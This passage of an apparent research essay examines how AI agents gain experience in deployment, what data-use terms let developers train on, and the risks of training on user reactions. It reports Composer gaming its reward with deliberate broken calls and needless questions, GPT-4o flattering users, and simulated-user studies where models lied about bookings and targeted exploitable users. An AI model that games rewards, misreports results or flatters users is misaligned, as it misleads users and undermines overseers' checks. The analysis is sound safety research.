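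Use can spread much faster within a single company. In January 2026, OpenAI's legal and recruiting staff hardly used Codex. By early April it produced about 20% of the text they generated with OpenAI's tools, and within another month about 75%. But OpenAI puts no limits on its employees' use and ran training sessions to encourage it. At other organizations, Codex produced only 1.9% of the average legal worker's AI output. Johnston and colleagues present OpenAI as an early example of what others may do later, but a company that builds the agent may not be a good guide to how a hospital or a law firm will use it.

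In its March report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) found that the ten most common tasks in its chat app fell from 24% of conversations in November 2025 to 19% in February 2026, partly because coding had moved to Claude Code. Coding's share of API traffic grew over the same period. Chat use therefore became more varied, while API traffic, which contains most of the agents' actions, became more focused on code.

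### Many topics, few kinds of consequence

An agent that drafts a lease, a lesson plan and a market report has worked in three fields, but each time it wrote a document that a user then kept, changed or discarded. An agent that moves a database, changes a firewall rule and releases a new payment page has worked only in software, but each action sets off a different chain of effects. Richens and Everitt's theorem concerns robustness to changes in cause and effect, so the second agent has probably gained the more useful experience. Counting fields therefore overstates both how much the concentration in software limits agents' experience and how much the spread into office documents adds to it.

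The contrast between the range of requests and how little the model itself does is clearest in chat. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) classified what people got from Claude's chat app and from Cowork, its agent for general office work. Explanations made up 17% of the results, documents and reports 15%, and guidance 11%. People asked for sleep advice before dawn and recipes in the early evening. Few training environments cover such a range. But in most of these conversations Claude's only action is to write an answer, and the effects of a recipe or a travel plan happen away from the computer.

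Agents also get less feedback on each piece of work as they become more independent. Anthropic rated Claude's autonomy on a five-point scale and found it higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork for 26 of 31 types of output. When the output was a blog post or article, the median chat or Cowork conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt. Claude made more of the choices in Claude Code, but the record contains hardly any user feedback on them.

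Financial tools may be an exception, because a payment has a definite result that does not depend on anyone's opinion. Stein found fast growth in tools that let agents carry out transactions. But most action tools were for occupations with medium stakes. Stein rated stakes using a US survey that asks workers how much their decisions affect other people and their employer's money or reputation. The rating applies to the whole occupation, so a tool for a high-stakes job counts as high-stakes even if an agent uses it only to schedule a meeting.

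### What approval and reversibility keep agents from learning

In Anthropic's sample, about 8,000 actions, or 0.8%, were irreversible. If a company's agents made 100 million calls a day, the same share would be 800,000 irreversible actions a day, enough in principle for a model to learn a great deal from.

The category is so small that a low error rate could greatly distort the estimate. If Claude mislabeled one in 200 reversible calls as irreversible, about 5,000 of the 8,000 would be mistakes. Irreversible actions also aren't necessarily important. Nobody can unsend a customer email, but thousands of nearly identical delivery notices would teach an agent very little. A faulty software release, by contrast, may be easy to undo and still cost a shop a day's sales.

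Letting an agent try things is acceptable when its actions can be undone. A coding agent can change a file, run the tests and restore the old version if they fail, so its mistakes do little harm. But it can do the same in a simulated coding environment, so the actions people most readily hand over are often ones that simulations already reproduce well. Simulations are much worse at reproducing lasting effects, such as a client losing patience or competitors matching a price cut, and people have the most reason to prevent an agent from causing those on its own.

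Human approval has a similar effect, because the log contains results only for the proposals that people allowed. Anthropic treats its 73% figure for human involvement as an upper bound, since Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Some customers may review the work later, outside Anthropic's view. People were less involved in harder tasks. On the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, 87% of calls had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler.

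Users also give Claude Code more autonomy as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users interrupted more often, though, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Letting the agent act and interrupting it is better for learning than approving every step, because the agent can take actions that a cautious user would have blocked. In about a third of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction.

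Claude also stopped on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of its stops, it offered a choice between approaches and left the decision to the user.

In a survey of 2,063 developers by the research firm SlashData in the third quarter of 2026, only 7% said that nothing limited the autonomy they gave to agents, according to ITmedia's *「AIエージェントに開発を任せ切れない」 “見えない実行コスト”が自律性を妨げる*. Another figure from the survey shows that 34% held back because they could not easily estimate what a task would cost. SlashData concluded that developers were mainly concerned about controlling an agent's access, code changes and costs, rather than about whether it could do the work. Better models alone may therefore not persuade these developers to let agents do more.

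Review also delays the consequences of an agent's work. According to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026), Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University studied more than 700 companies before and after they adopted coding agents. The companies produced 30% more lines of code, but there was no statistically significant change in how quickly they completed whole features. The average time between submitting a change and adding it to the project rose by 49%, and the share of changes that reviewers sent back for correction nearly doubled. Other changes at these companies may have contributed, but the results suggest that the number of agents' actions is growing faster than the number that reach users.

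Reviewers also wrote 35% more comments on each change. Many of these comments presumably explain what was wrong with an agent's code, but they are stored in the companies' own systems, where the model's developer may never see them.

Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents at Anthropic spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Setting up and supervising agents rose from 10% of interactive AI sessions there in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. An agent learns nothing new about the world while it waits, so running more agents will add little experience unless people check their work faster or check less of it.

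## Which of this experience may developers train on?

Developers need permission to train on what their agents do for users, and whether they have it depends mostly on the type of account. Personal plans usually allow training if the user agrees or doesn't object, while business plans usually rule it out unless the customer opts in.

### What the terms allow

In August 2025, Anthropic announced that people on Claude's Free, Pro and Max plans could choose whether to let it train on their chats and coding sessions (*Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, 2025). Anyone who had not decided by October 8 had to do so before they could continue using Claude. The choice applies to new conversations and to old ones that the user resumes. Anthropic will not use deleted conversations in future training.

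GitHub made a similar change to Copilot on April 24, 2026, but it trains on data from personal accounts unless the user opts out. According to GitHub, this data may include prompts, the code around the cursor, file names and the suggestions a user accepted or modified. Cursor and Tencent use the same kinds of reactions to suggestions as training signals. Under its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service*, GitHub does not train on code stored in a private project, but it may train on the parts that Copilot processes while someone is working on that code. Opting out stops only future collection.

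The table compares these plans with the business terms in Anthropic's *Data usage* and the terms in Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*. Cursor's Privacy Mode setting stops the company from training on a user's data.

| Account | Default | How to change it | Retention | What the developer may train on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Free, Pro and Max, including Claude Code | User must choose | Privacy settings | 5 years with training, 30 days without | Chats and coding sessions |
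| Claude Team, Enterprise and API | No training | Organization opts in | 30 days, or none for some Enterprise customers | Only what the organization provides |
| Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ | Training | User opts out | No period given | Prompts, outputs, code context, reactions to suggestions, ratings |
| Copilot Business and Enterprise | No training | No opt-in listed | No period given | Nothing |
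| Cursor, individual plans | Data sharing on, according to some users | Turn on Privacy Mode | No period given | Codebase data, prompts, editor actions, code snippets |
| Cursor, Teams and Enterprise | No training (Privacy Mode on) | Turn off Privacy Mode, unless an administrator enforces it | Most model providers keep nothing | Nothing while Privacy Mode is on |

OpenAI also distinguishes between users who allow training and users who don't. Its study of long Codex requests drew only on individual accounts that allowed training. The evidence on Google is weaker. *Data privacy for commercial use* is a post on Google's developer forum about the coding tool Antigravity. In it, a developer reads the terms as allowing training by default on data from personal accounts, but not on data from access through Google's business services. The developer could not find a way to use Antigravity through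 those services.

The retention periods matter because some effects of an agent's work take months to appear. If an agent designs a database badly, the problem may become obvious only when the customer's business has doubled in size. After 30 days, Anthropic would no longer have the session, even if the customer reported the problem and gave permission to use it. If Anthropic kept the session for five years, it could still connect the problem to the session, but only if someone told it what had happened.

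### Does Cursor train on its users by default?

Cursor trains on its users' reactions, but Christopher Penn (2026) wrote in *Warning* that the company does not train on users' data by default. He is a marketing data scientist and notes that he is not a lawyer.

Under a May 2026 version of its privacy policy, Cursor may train on a user's inputs and the suggestions they receive only if its safety checks flag them, the user reports them, or the user has "explicitly agreed" to the training. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, quotes this version.

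Several users, however, describe giving that agreement just to get started. In *Where to turn off data sharing?*, a user on Cursor's forum complains that the installer would not continue until they ticked a box turning on data sharing. The user who wrote *Privacy mode settings don't show until you log in* had a similar experience with a version from July 2025 and could not find the setting until they had signed in. A third user, in *What are the default privacy settings for different plans?*, reports that the free plan starts on "Share Data". According to Defra's *Cursor*, guidance from the UK's environment department, Free and Pro users must select their own privacy setting, while Business and Enterprise accounts get Privacy Mode automatically.

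Penn's claim and Cursor's practice are therefore compatible. Cursor needs an individual user's agreement to train on their data, but the user may give it during installation and then have to find the setting to withdraw it. Three complaints are weak evidence of how the installer works today. But if Cursor's live training follows these terms, it uses mostly individuals' data and very little from companies.

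### Cursor's data after the sale to SpaceX

In April 2026, four months before the sale was complete, Cursor announced a partnership with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI division, to speed up its model training. In June, Fortune (2026) quoted a SpaceX statement that the two companies had been training a model together for the past few months.

The figure of trillions of tokens of Cursor data comes from Cursor's own announcement of Grok 4.5 and is plausible. If Cursor's live training loop collected 3 billion tokens per cycle and ran four cycles a day, it would gather a trillion tokens in about 83 days.

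But the number of tokens is a poor measure of how much interventional experience the data contain. If an agent reads 50,000 tokens of files and then makes a 200-token edit, most of the tokens in that session are text that somebody else wrote. Cursor's users can also choose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If the data include those sessions, Grok learned partly from other models' choices, and users' reasons for choosing a model may have affected how well the work turned out. New sessions may soon exclude OpenAI's models. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI proposed to stop supplying them on November 12 because it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms.

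The joint training may also conflict with a promise in Cursor's February 2026 listing in Slack's app directory that data from users with Privacy Mode off would "never" go to third-party training. SpaceX did not yet own Cursor when Grok 4.5 came out, but Cursor may have considered this its own training, since it helped to train the model and calls it "our most intelligent model". The announcement does not specify which company held the data or which users it came from.

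Penn expected the sale to settle the matter in SpaceX's favor, because both companies' privacy policies let a buyer take over existing user data without asking users again. Cursor's data-use page, which ConductAtlas captured in September, still allows Cursor to "train our models" on data from users with Privacy Mode off. Those models now include Grok, so the same wording covers more than it did a year earlier.

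The terms are less clear for Grok Bot, the personal agent that SpaceX introduced in August. Grok Bot could bring in much more varied work than a code editor does. In the Cursor forum thread *Privacy and Term of Use of Grok Bot with Cursor account*, yu-iskw asked whether it had an equivalent of Privacy Mode and was told that Privacy Mode itself applies and prevents training by Cursor, xAI or anyone else. On the same question, a later help page, Cursor's *Privacy and data*, says only that Grok Bot is a separate product "with its own data flows". The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reports that Cursor engineers discovered a potential problem in the weeks before Grok Bot's launch, but their investigation does not establish that any confidential data reached SpaceX.

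### Collecting data and training on it

A company that promises not to train on users' data may still collect it. Grok Build was SpaceXAI's own coding tool before Cursor's editor took the name. According to Playtech's *Grok Build a încărcat codul complet al utilizatorilor în cloud*, an independent researcher known as Cereblab found that the tool uploaded users' entire projects to cloud storage, including the full history of changes. In one test, it uploaded a file that the researcher had told the agent not to open. Turning off the training setting did not stop the uploads. SpaceXAI disabled the uploads after the findings came out, and Elon Musk promised to delete the data, but no independent audit has confirmed the deletion.

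Some companies store records that they may not train on. Cursor's *Privacy and Data Governance* explains that Anthropic keeps the inputs and outputs of its Claude Fable models to check for harmful use, even when a business uses the models through Cursor. Anthropic may not use these records for training.

Data can also enter training by accident. When Cursor released Grok 4.5, it disclosed that the training data had included an old copy of Cursor's own code, which gave the model an unfair advantage on CursorBench. Customers have reason to worry that their code could be included by mistake too. That may be why some organizations don't rely on the settings alone. WSU's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* (2026) bars the university's staff from using personal Copilot plans on its code unless they have disabled training and obtained written approval. In the code editor Zed, individual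 members of a business account cannot opt in to sharing their data (*Privacy for Business*).

### What the exclusions remove

The exclusions could remove a larger share of weighty tasks than of tasks overall. In an invented example, suppose that agents complete 600 tasks for individuals and 400 for businesses, and that 5% of the individuals' tasks (30) and 30% of the businesses' tasks (120) are weighty. A developer who can train only on the individuals' tasks keeps 60% of all tasks but only 20% of the weighty ones. If half of the individuals opt out, regardless of what they are working on, those shares fall to 30% and 10%.

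A developer can give extra weight to the few high-stakes tasks that remain, but this doesn't help with kinds of work that individuals never do. A person might use a personal account to plan a budget but probably not to run a hospital's payroll, so reweighting data from personal accounts won't show what happens when an agent makes a payroll mistake.

Even if every business gave permission, the developer would often not find out what the agent's actions led to. An agent built on the API runs inside the customer's own software. Suppose it handles refunds for a shop:

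1. The model writes a short piece of text asking to refund $60 on a particular order.
2. The shop's software reads this text and issues the refund.
3. The software sends the result, such as "refund issued", back to the model with its next request.
4. The model tells the shopper that the money is on its way.

The developer's servers receive the text of the request and the result from the shop's software. The log contains the agent's action and the words "refund issued", so it looks like a success. The servers don't receive later outcomes, such as whether the shopper comes back or whether an accountant finds three months later that the shop had already refunded the order. By then, under the standard terms, Anthropic would also have deleted its record of the conversation.

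A developer that makes both the model and the agent can see more. Claude Code runs on the user's computer and sends Anthropic the prompts and the model's outputs. Because Claude has to read files and error messages, the conversation also contains much of what its commands did. Claude Code also reports operational data, but these contain no code, so Anthropic would not learn that a user rewrote all of Claude's work the next morning unless the user opened another session on the same project. Cursor makes the editor, so it can also record later edits, and it uses them to measure whether users keep Composer's changes. Neither company automatically learns whether the finished program lost its owner money.

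Some privacy arrangements also prevent a developer from repeating a customer's task. Cursor's cloud agents work on a copy of the customer's project, which Cursor deletes when the agent finishes. If Cursor kept the copy, it could have the agent try the same task 16 times and compare the results, as it does in simulation. Customers can also have the agent's commands run on their own machines, while Cursor's servers run only the model and the software that directs it.

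### Partial remedies

Developers can ask businesses to volunteer their data. Under Anthropic's Development Partner Program, an organization's administrator can let Anthropic train on the organization's Claude Code sessions. The program covers only customers who use Anthropic's own API, not those who reach Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, trains its own models, such as Mellum, on detailed code data. It collects this data from companies only if an administrator turns on sharing, and from individuals on commercial licenses only if they agree. Sharing is on by default for its free non-commercial license. The businesses most willing to volunteer are probably those with the least sensitive work, so these programs may add many more sessions without adding many consequential ones.

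A company can also learn from its own staff. GitHub reports that training on the interactions of Microsoft employees brought "meaningful improvements", including higher acceptance rates in several programming languages, and it plans to add those of GitHub's employees. It does not say how large the gains were, and, as with Tab, part of them could come from making fewer suggestions. Staff data have an advantage over user data because the company owns the systems its employees work in and could find out whether a change reached customers, caused a failure or had to be undone. A large company also employs lawyers, recruiters and accountants, so the records needn't be limited to code, although they would still describe how one company works.

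Another option is to train the model on the customer's own systems, so that the records never leave the business. Cursor showed that this can work when it trained Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5 on its own computing systems, so Moonshot AI did not need to see its data. Few hospitals or law firms have the staff to do the same. An AI company could instead train a separate copy of its model for each customer, but then the lessons from one business would not reach the others. If 100 hospitals of equal size each had their own copy, each copy would learn from only 1% of their combined records.

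Some developers are looking for business records elsewhere. *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SpaceX has discussed buying customer records from defunct startups to train Grok. In Europe, a failed company cannot sell data that it never had the right to use for training. Such records might show how businesses dealt with their customers and perhaps the outcomes, which an agent's log often lacks. But people made the decisions, so the records would be observational data for Grok.

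## What goes wrong when a model is trained on its users' reactions?

Training on users' reactions makes a model more likely to repeat whatever raised its reward, including reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing the work. Cursor and OpenAI have both published cases from deployed products, and experiments with simulated users suggest that the problem could get much worse.

### How Composer avoided bad scores

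When Composer made an invalid tool call, Cursor originally discarded the example before training. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then never received a negative reward.

Hypothetical rewards of +1 for a success and −1 for a failure illustrate the incentive. Discarding an example has the same effect as giving it a reward of 0.

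| Composer's action | Easy task (80% chance of success) | Hard task (20% chance of success) |
|---|---|---|
| Valid attempt | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Broken call, example discarded | 0 | 0 |
| Broken call, counted as a failure | −1 | −1 |

Discarding broken calls from the training data can indirectly make them more likely. Suppose Composer initially makes a valid attempt at 90% of hard tasks and a broken call on the other 10%. The valid attempts get an average reward of −0.6, so training makes them less likely. Since the probabilities must add up to one, broken calls become more likely, and eventually Composer rarely attempts hard tasks. Cursor fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples, so that a valid attempt at a hard task scores better than a broken call.

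Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward comes from the edits it makes, and it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but there was no penalty for asking too often, so nothing in the reward pushed the editing rate back up.

Suppose an edit earns +1 if the user keeps it and −1 if they reject it, and users keep 30% of the edits that Composer makes immediately. If the request is ambiguous, asking a clarifying question first raises this share to 80%. If the request is clear but hard, the user's answer doesn't help, and Composer never writes the code.

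| Composer's response | Hard but clear request | Ambiguous request |
|---|---|---|
| Edit immediately | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Ask, at no cost | 0 | +0.6 |
| Ask, at a cost of 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.1 |

When there is no penalty for asking a question, asking is better than editing for both the clear request and the ambiguous one. With a penalty of 0.5, editing becomes better for the clear request, but asking is still better for the ambiguous one. Cursor changed its reward to stabilize the editing rate but has not published the new formula.

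Cursor Tab's reward has the same structure, because showing no suggestion earns 0. That suits Tab, since a programmer who gets no suggestion keeps typing, but someone who asks Composer to fix a bug is waiting for the fix.

### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues consider reward hacking a bigger risk in live training than in simulation, because the model can exploit any flaw in how the product collects data, converts them into signals and calculates the reward. But they also argue that hacking is more likely to be caught in live training. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and will object, so each attempted hack helps developers find a flaw to fix.

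The argument depends on the reward capturing what users want, which the reward failed to do in both Composer cases. Users were presumably annoyed when they got a needless question instead of an edit, but their annoyance did not affect the reward enough to stop the behavior. Jackson and colleagues say monitoring caught the fall in edits, but do not explain how they found the broken calls.

Monitoring has caught cheating in simulation too. For some of Composer 2.5's training tasks, Cursor removed a feature from a working codebase and had the model rebuild it to pass tests. In one case, the model found a leftover cache from a type checker, a program that looks for mismatched data, and worked out the cache's format to recover a deleted function signature. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct an outside library's interface. Cursor found both cases with monitoring tools that use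 AI agents. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, Cursor also saw Composer 2 start to write long chains of reasoning in code comments, or to use only the terminal, while training in simulation. Cursor adds new rewards when it sees behavior like this.

Live use does remove one source of cheating. A user who wants a new feature has no deleted copy of it for the model to find. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Cassano said that a model that detects a fake environment will try tricks to get a better reward. But users can object only to what they notice. They will notice if an agent doesn't make an edit, but they may not notice a false report or flattery.

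### Flattery in ChatGPT

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time. It finished the release the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

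OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI published on May 2, 2025, gives more detail. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and the GPT‑4o update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

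An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 on the primary signal and 0.9 on the ratings. The table shows the combined scores for different weights on the ratings.

| Weight on users' ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
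| 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

If one change raises the weight from 0.2 to 0.3, the candid answer still scores higher than the flattering one. If the same update includes a second change of the same size, the flattering answer scores higher, even though a developer who tested each change separately would have found nothing wrong.

Training can then turn a slight preference into a strong habit. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as the tendency to endorse a user's false belief when the prompt reveals it, and relates it to how hard a developer optimizes for the reward. One way to optimize is to have the model write N answers and keep the one with the highest reward. If 10% of the model's answers are flattering and the reward always ranks those highest, the chance of keeping a flattering answer is 10% when N is 1, 65% when N is 10 and over 99% when N is 50.

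OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked good before release, but none of its release tests tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of users' positive reactions, and later said this was "the wrong call".

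Like Composer's A/B test, this one was a poor check, because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings as the new reward.

OpenAI did not measure how much each change contributed, so the ratings may have been only part of the cause. Meta's experiment with hearts, in which helpfulness fell, is clearer evidence because only the weight on the hearts differed. The OpenAI episode partly supports Cursor's argument, since wide use exposed in three days a problem that the tests had missed. But the users in the A/B test had approved of the same model.

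### What a model learns from users it can read

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* came out several months before the GPT-4o episode. In it, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on ratings from users simulated by language models in four kinds of conversation. In each round, the researchers collected conversations with the current model, labeled the best-rated ones thumbs up and the worst-rated ones thumbs down, and trained the model on those labels.

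| Conversation | What users rated highly | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a ticket | Not hearing about an error | To claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice about a risky choice | Conversations after they took the risk and enjoyed it | To leave out the dangers |
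| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme opinions |

The model had safety training beforehand and behaved well almost everywhere except in some conversations about risky choices. The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. Versions of Google's Gemma 2 with up to 27 billion parameters also developed the harmful behavior.

Every simulated user in these runs gave ratings that a model could exploit, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with users who mostly gave sensible ratings and a minority who rewarded harmful encouragement. A short background description hinted at each user's character, such as being independent or easily convinced by the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users and gave the others appropriate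 advice. Random errors in 2% of ratings would hardly have affected training, but the model could recognize the exploitable users and raise its reward by treating them differently.

The usual remedies worked poorly. Williams and colleagues mixed in standard safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, but this had little effect on the harm. They also had another model, GPT-4o mini, filter out harmful conversations. Filtering often helped, but in the booking conversations it led the model to stop lying about successful bookings and steer users away from booking instead, for example with remarks about the weather in New York.

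The harmful models often scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. For the model that targeted 2% of users, there was no difference in scores. A test that samples ordinary conversations will rarely include the few people whom the model treats differently. Adding safety examples improved the test scores even where it did not reduce the harm.

These experiments used only simulated users, which the researchers designed to reward bad behavior. The results therefore show what training can do when such feedback exists, but not how common that feedback is. Williams and colleagues also tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, which they expected to make manipulation worse, but training was too unstable for them to find a significant increase.

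### When the model cannot tell users apart

Most chatbots receive no description of a user's character. Zhang, Xie and colleagues studied this situation in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model, to comfort simulated users, with rewards based on each user's emotional reaction. Some users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, but the model was not told this. The researchers varied the share of such users from 0% to 50% and kept the rest of the training the same.

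They tested the results on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. In half the posts, readers had blamed the poster. A judge model counted a reply as an endorsement if it told the poster they were not in the wrong and named no fault of theirs. Two human annotators labeled 150 replies and mostly agreed with the judge.

For every ten percentage points of validation-seekers among the training users, the model endorsed at-fault posters about 3 to 4 points more often. With no validation-seekers, the endorsement rate stayed at the original 34%. Adding "if I'm in the wrong here, tell me directly" to a post made almost no difference. Endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 11 points with such a request and 13 points without one.

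Zhang and colleagues asked whether the model had become worse at telling who was at fault or had only become readier to endorse people. Let H be the share of not-at-fault posters whom the model endorses and F the share of at-fault posters, and let z convert a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where d′ measures how well the model separates the two groups and c measures how reluctant it is to endorse anyone. The original model had H = 61% and F = 34%, which gives d′ = 0.69 and c = 0.07. The researchers estimate that raising the share of validation-seekers from 0% to 50% lowers c by 0.46 and raises d′ slightly, by 0.12. By my arithmetic's standard formula these values correspond to H of about 79% and F of about 50%. The trained model could still separate the groups about as well as before, but it endorsed far more people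 in both.

When Zhang and colleagues told the model during training what each user wanted, it behaved much like the model in the therapy experiment. It endorsed at least 96% of the people who asked for validation, whether or not they were at fault, and endorsed other at-fault posters less often than the original model did. Remembering each user may therefore push a model toward targeting those who want validation, while starting every conversation afresh may push it toward leniency with everyone. OpenAI observed that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

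This result comes from one small model with simulated users, and it varied between training runs. Zhang and colleagues also compared six publicly released models that other developers had trained for empathy with the models they started from. Five of the six were more likely than their starting models to endorse posters who were at fault and had asked for honesty. The empathy-trained models differ from their starting models in several ways, so the mixture of users may not be the reason.

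### Deliberately corrupted feedback

Some people may give misleading feedback as a joke or to cause harm. While a model's weights stay fixed, someone who misleads it mostly affects their own session. If the developer trains on that session, the effect can reach everyone who uses the next version. The software engineer Goedecke adds in *What's so hard about continuous learning?* that the damage could stay hidden until much later, when the model is doing something sensitive such as making a payment.

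A large batch of data dilutes what a few people contribute, and a developer can also limit the influence of any one account. The therapy experiment is a reason not to rely on dilution alone, because a small group's feedback can still shape how the model behaves in situations it associates with that group.

Goedecke also argues that training often makes a model worse even when the feedback is honest. He considers changing the weights the easy part and automating it the hard part, because people currently have to watch each training run and abandon the ones that fail.

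### Testing a model that keeps changing

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) gives an example of how safety tests go out of date when a model keeps learning after release. Suppose a coding assistant refuses to write an attack program, and some users object that they are security professionals. Many of them are telling the truth, and they are happier when the assistant helps. If the assistant trains on their satisfaction, it will gradually refuse less, even though nobody has attacked it, and the original test result will no longer describe the model in use.

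The concern in the essay is about models that learn continuously, which its author did not think was happening at scale with the most advanced models. Cursor's loop falls between continuous learning and the usual practice of leaving a released model unchanged, because Cursor freezes and tests each checkpoint but can release up to four a day. If an outside evaluator took two weeks to test one checkpoint, Cursor could release up to 56 more in that time.

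Tests before each release can also miss a slow decline. Suppose a developer tests every checkpoint on 1,000 requests that the model should refuse, and the first checkpoint refuses 90% of them. Two identical models could easily differ by 2.6 percentage points by chance, so a checkpoint that refuses 0.2 points less often than the previous one would pass. If every checkpoint declined by that much, the refusal rate would fall to 80% after 50 checkpoints, which would take less than two weeks on Cursor's schedule. Comparing each checkpoint with a fixed older version would reveal the decline after about 13 releases.

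Besides CursorBench, the *Composer 2 Technical Report* lists tests of how the model handles ambiguous requests, follows instructions and responds to interruptions. Another test checks that it doesn't edit code when the user has only asked a question. A model that had stopped making risky edits would do well on that test, so the developer also needs tests for too little editing.

OpenAI responded to the GPT-4o episode by adding sycophancy tests to its release process and deciding that behavior problems could block a launch, even when A/B results were good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for some updates. Releasing to a small group first limits the harm only if the developer measures the right thing in that group.

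Returning to an older version is the last resort. OpenAI took roughly three days to recognize its problem. In that time, a developer on Cursor's schedule could have released about 12 checkpoints, each trained on reactions to the one before. To go back, the developer would have to identify the last good checkpoint and discard the later updates, including any useful ones. Restoring the old weights would not undo changes the agent had already made to users' files.

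The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay proposes further safeguards. Developers could limit how far a model may drift before it needs retesting, and log what it learns from use. They could also separate the parts of the model that produce safe behavior from the parts that learn, or let regulators monitor the model continuously. The essay acknowledges that none of these ideas is fully developed. If a model trains on the tests, more frequent testing may also teach it to pass them instead of teaching it to be safe.

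### Learning about approval instead of success

The simulated booking agent had interventional experience. It chose a tool call, received an error and saw how the user reacted to what it said next. From this it could learn P(approval|do(message)), the chance that a given message gets a good rating. But the user could not see the tool's output, so the rating for "your ticket is booked" was the same whether or not the ticket existed. The agent therefore could not learn P(success|do(action)), the chance that a given action gets the user a ticket, from such ratings, however many it collected.

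Similarly, the model trained on emotional reactions became much better at pleasing its users but hardly better at judging who was in the wrong. Users' approval is a better measure of success when they can check the work, for example by running the code and seeing it crash, than when the consequences come later or where they can't see them.

A user's own judgment of results can also be distorted. Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between options and learns from what happens. One option works half the time, but the person mistakes 20% of its failures for successes. It then seems to work 60% of the time (0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5), and the person chooses exactly as an unbiased person would if it really worked 60% of the time. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that an observer who sees only the choices can never tell these two people apart.

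Biechy and colleagues also prove that an observer can detect confirmation bias, in which people discount bad results more heavily the more confident they are. The observer deliberately makes an option fail several times in a row, and a biased person keeps choosing it after an unbiased person would have given up. A company could hardly run this test by deliberately spoiling its customers' work, and the proof does not cover people who misjudge results at a constant rate, like the person in the example.

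A developer who records results as well as reactions does not face this limit. Cursor could penalize broken tool calls because its software can detect an invalid call without asking the user. In the booking experiment, the error message was also available, but the reward did not depend on it. A penalty for claiming success after an error would have removed the reason to lie, though the filtering experiment suggests that the model might then have talked people out of their trips. Rewarding the agent only when the airline's records show that the person got the ticket they asked for would discourage both behaviors.

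## Must the lessons reach the weights?

A company that keeps its model's weights fixed avoids the risks of training on users' reactions, and its agents can still learn from use. An agent that runs a command, reads the error and tries a different command has experimented. If it writes down what worked, it can start the next session with that knowledge. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, treats this as a form of continual learning, which means lasting improvement from experience gained after release. Researchers disagree about whether such notes are enough or whether some lessons have to change the weights.

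### One lesson in two sessions

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent 40 questions about a database it has never seen. Table and column names are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share of those 15 that it leaves unused.

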